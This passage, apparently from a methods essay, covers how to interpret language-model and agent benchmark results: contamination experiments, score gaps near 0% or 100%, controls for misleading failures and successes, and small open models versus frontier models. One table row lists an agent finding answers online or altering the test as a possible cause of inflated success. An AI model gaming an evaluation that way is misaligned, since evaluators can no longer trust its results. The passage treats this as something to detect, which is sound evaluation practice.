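In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) used this design to measure the effect of contamination. Each of 2,048 programming tasks depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could not work out, and gave four possible answers. The training data for one copy of each model included the fact 64 times, while the data for the other copy left it out. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the names and structure of the task. These figures can't be used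 to correct for contamination in general, because real benchmark problems can usually be solved without an arbitrary fact and Singh trained each copy only once.

### Scores close to zero or 100%

Percentage-point gains are hard to compare when one score starts near the top or bottom of the scale. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by four on every item:

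| Items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| Very hard | 2% | 7.5% | 5.5 |

The same underlying improvement can produce opposite results depending on which items are new. If the medium items are familiar and the very hard ones are new, the new items gain 24.5 points less than the familiar ones, which looks like a failure to generalise. If the easy items are familiar and the medium ones are new, the new items gain 22.7 points more.

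Enevoldsen and colleagues analyse their results in log-odds, a scale on which these three gains are equal. But if a model gets every item wrong both times, the test provides almost no information about improvement, even in log-odds. Researchers should use items that the baseline solves perhaps 20% to 80% of the time, and choose them using separate runs, since a model that passed an item partly by luck will tend to do worse on the next attempt.

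### What a failure may mean

The drop from 82% to 70% could still have causes other than poor generalisation:

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a fact, such as what "selvedge denim" means | Test the fact separately, or supply it in both versions |
| It misunderstood the job | Have it restate the job, and give it a practice order |
| It ran out of tokens or turns | Count these attempts and repeat them with a higher limit |
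| It chose the right product but wrote the action incorrectly | Test the format alone, and allow it to retry |
| It couldn't read part of the page | Ask it to copy out the relevant text |
| The order was impossible or the marking was wrong | Run a solver and have people mark a sample |
| The provider's software was faulty | Check familiar items against published scores |

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) shows why the second control matters. In an n-back task, a person or model reads a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter $n$ places earlier. Hu and Lewis tested several open models and found that poor performance came at least partly from misunderstanding the task or losing track of the instructions. An earlier study had taken GPT-3.5's lower scores at larger $n$ as a sign of limited working memory.

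Researchers need to apply each control to both versions of an item. If they supply missing facts or allow retries only in the new layout, they will hide part of the gap they are trying to measure. They also need to decide what the claim covers. A badly formatted click should count as a failure if the claim is that the agent is ready for use, but should be treated as a separate problem if the claim is only that it can plan a purchase.

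### What a success may mean

A high score in the new layout needs the same scrutiny:

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent remembers the order or its answer | Write new orders and keep them private |
| It has practised on very similar layouts | Search its training data, or test a more distant layout |
| An accidental clue gives the answer away | Remove the information it should need and see if it still succeeds |
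| It guessed | Repeat the order and compare the results with random choices |
| The marking accepts a wrong purchase | Have people check a sample of successes |
| It found the answer online or altered the test | Restrict its access and read the records of what it did |
| The harness did much of the work | Test the same model in another harness |

For instance, if an order asks for a red kettle under £30, researchers could delete the colours and prices from the product pages. An agent that still chooses correctly must be using something else, perhaps the position of the right product in the list.

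Success on one test can also reflect skill at that type of test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends looking at how scores on several tests relate. Tests of the same ability should rank models more similarly than tests of different abilities do. For the shopping agent, this could mean adding a booking site whose layout also changes. A second private benchmark serves the same purpose for frontier models.

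### Known data or the most capable models?

Controlled training gives the best evidence about causes, but its cost usually limits it to small models. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes that one extensive study of contamination used models with only 124 million parameters for this reason.

Tests of frontier models show how well the most capable systems perform, but usually can't show why. Comparing models trained before and after a benchmark's release rarely solves this. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) made this comparison with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for nine of the benchmarks, no model was old enough to be safe from contamination. In a comparison with 69 models, the few that were safe were much weaker than the rest, and the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how it was averaged.

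Large open models with public training data are a compromise. Researchers can search the data, train the models further and run the same matched pairs at several model sizes. An effect that stays similar as models grow is more likely to matter for frontier models, although the largest open models may still be much weaker than the best closed ones.

Suppose small agents trained in one shop layout have a gap of 12 points, while those trained in ten layouts have a gap of 2, and the same is true of larger open models. A frontier agent also has a gap of 2 points on the same test. These results would show that varied training can produce a gap this small, but not that it did so for the frontier agent, whose result may instead be due to its size or to practice in the test layout. To find out which, we would need its developer to disclose the training environments, or to train two versions that differ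 only in the number of layouts used.
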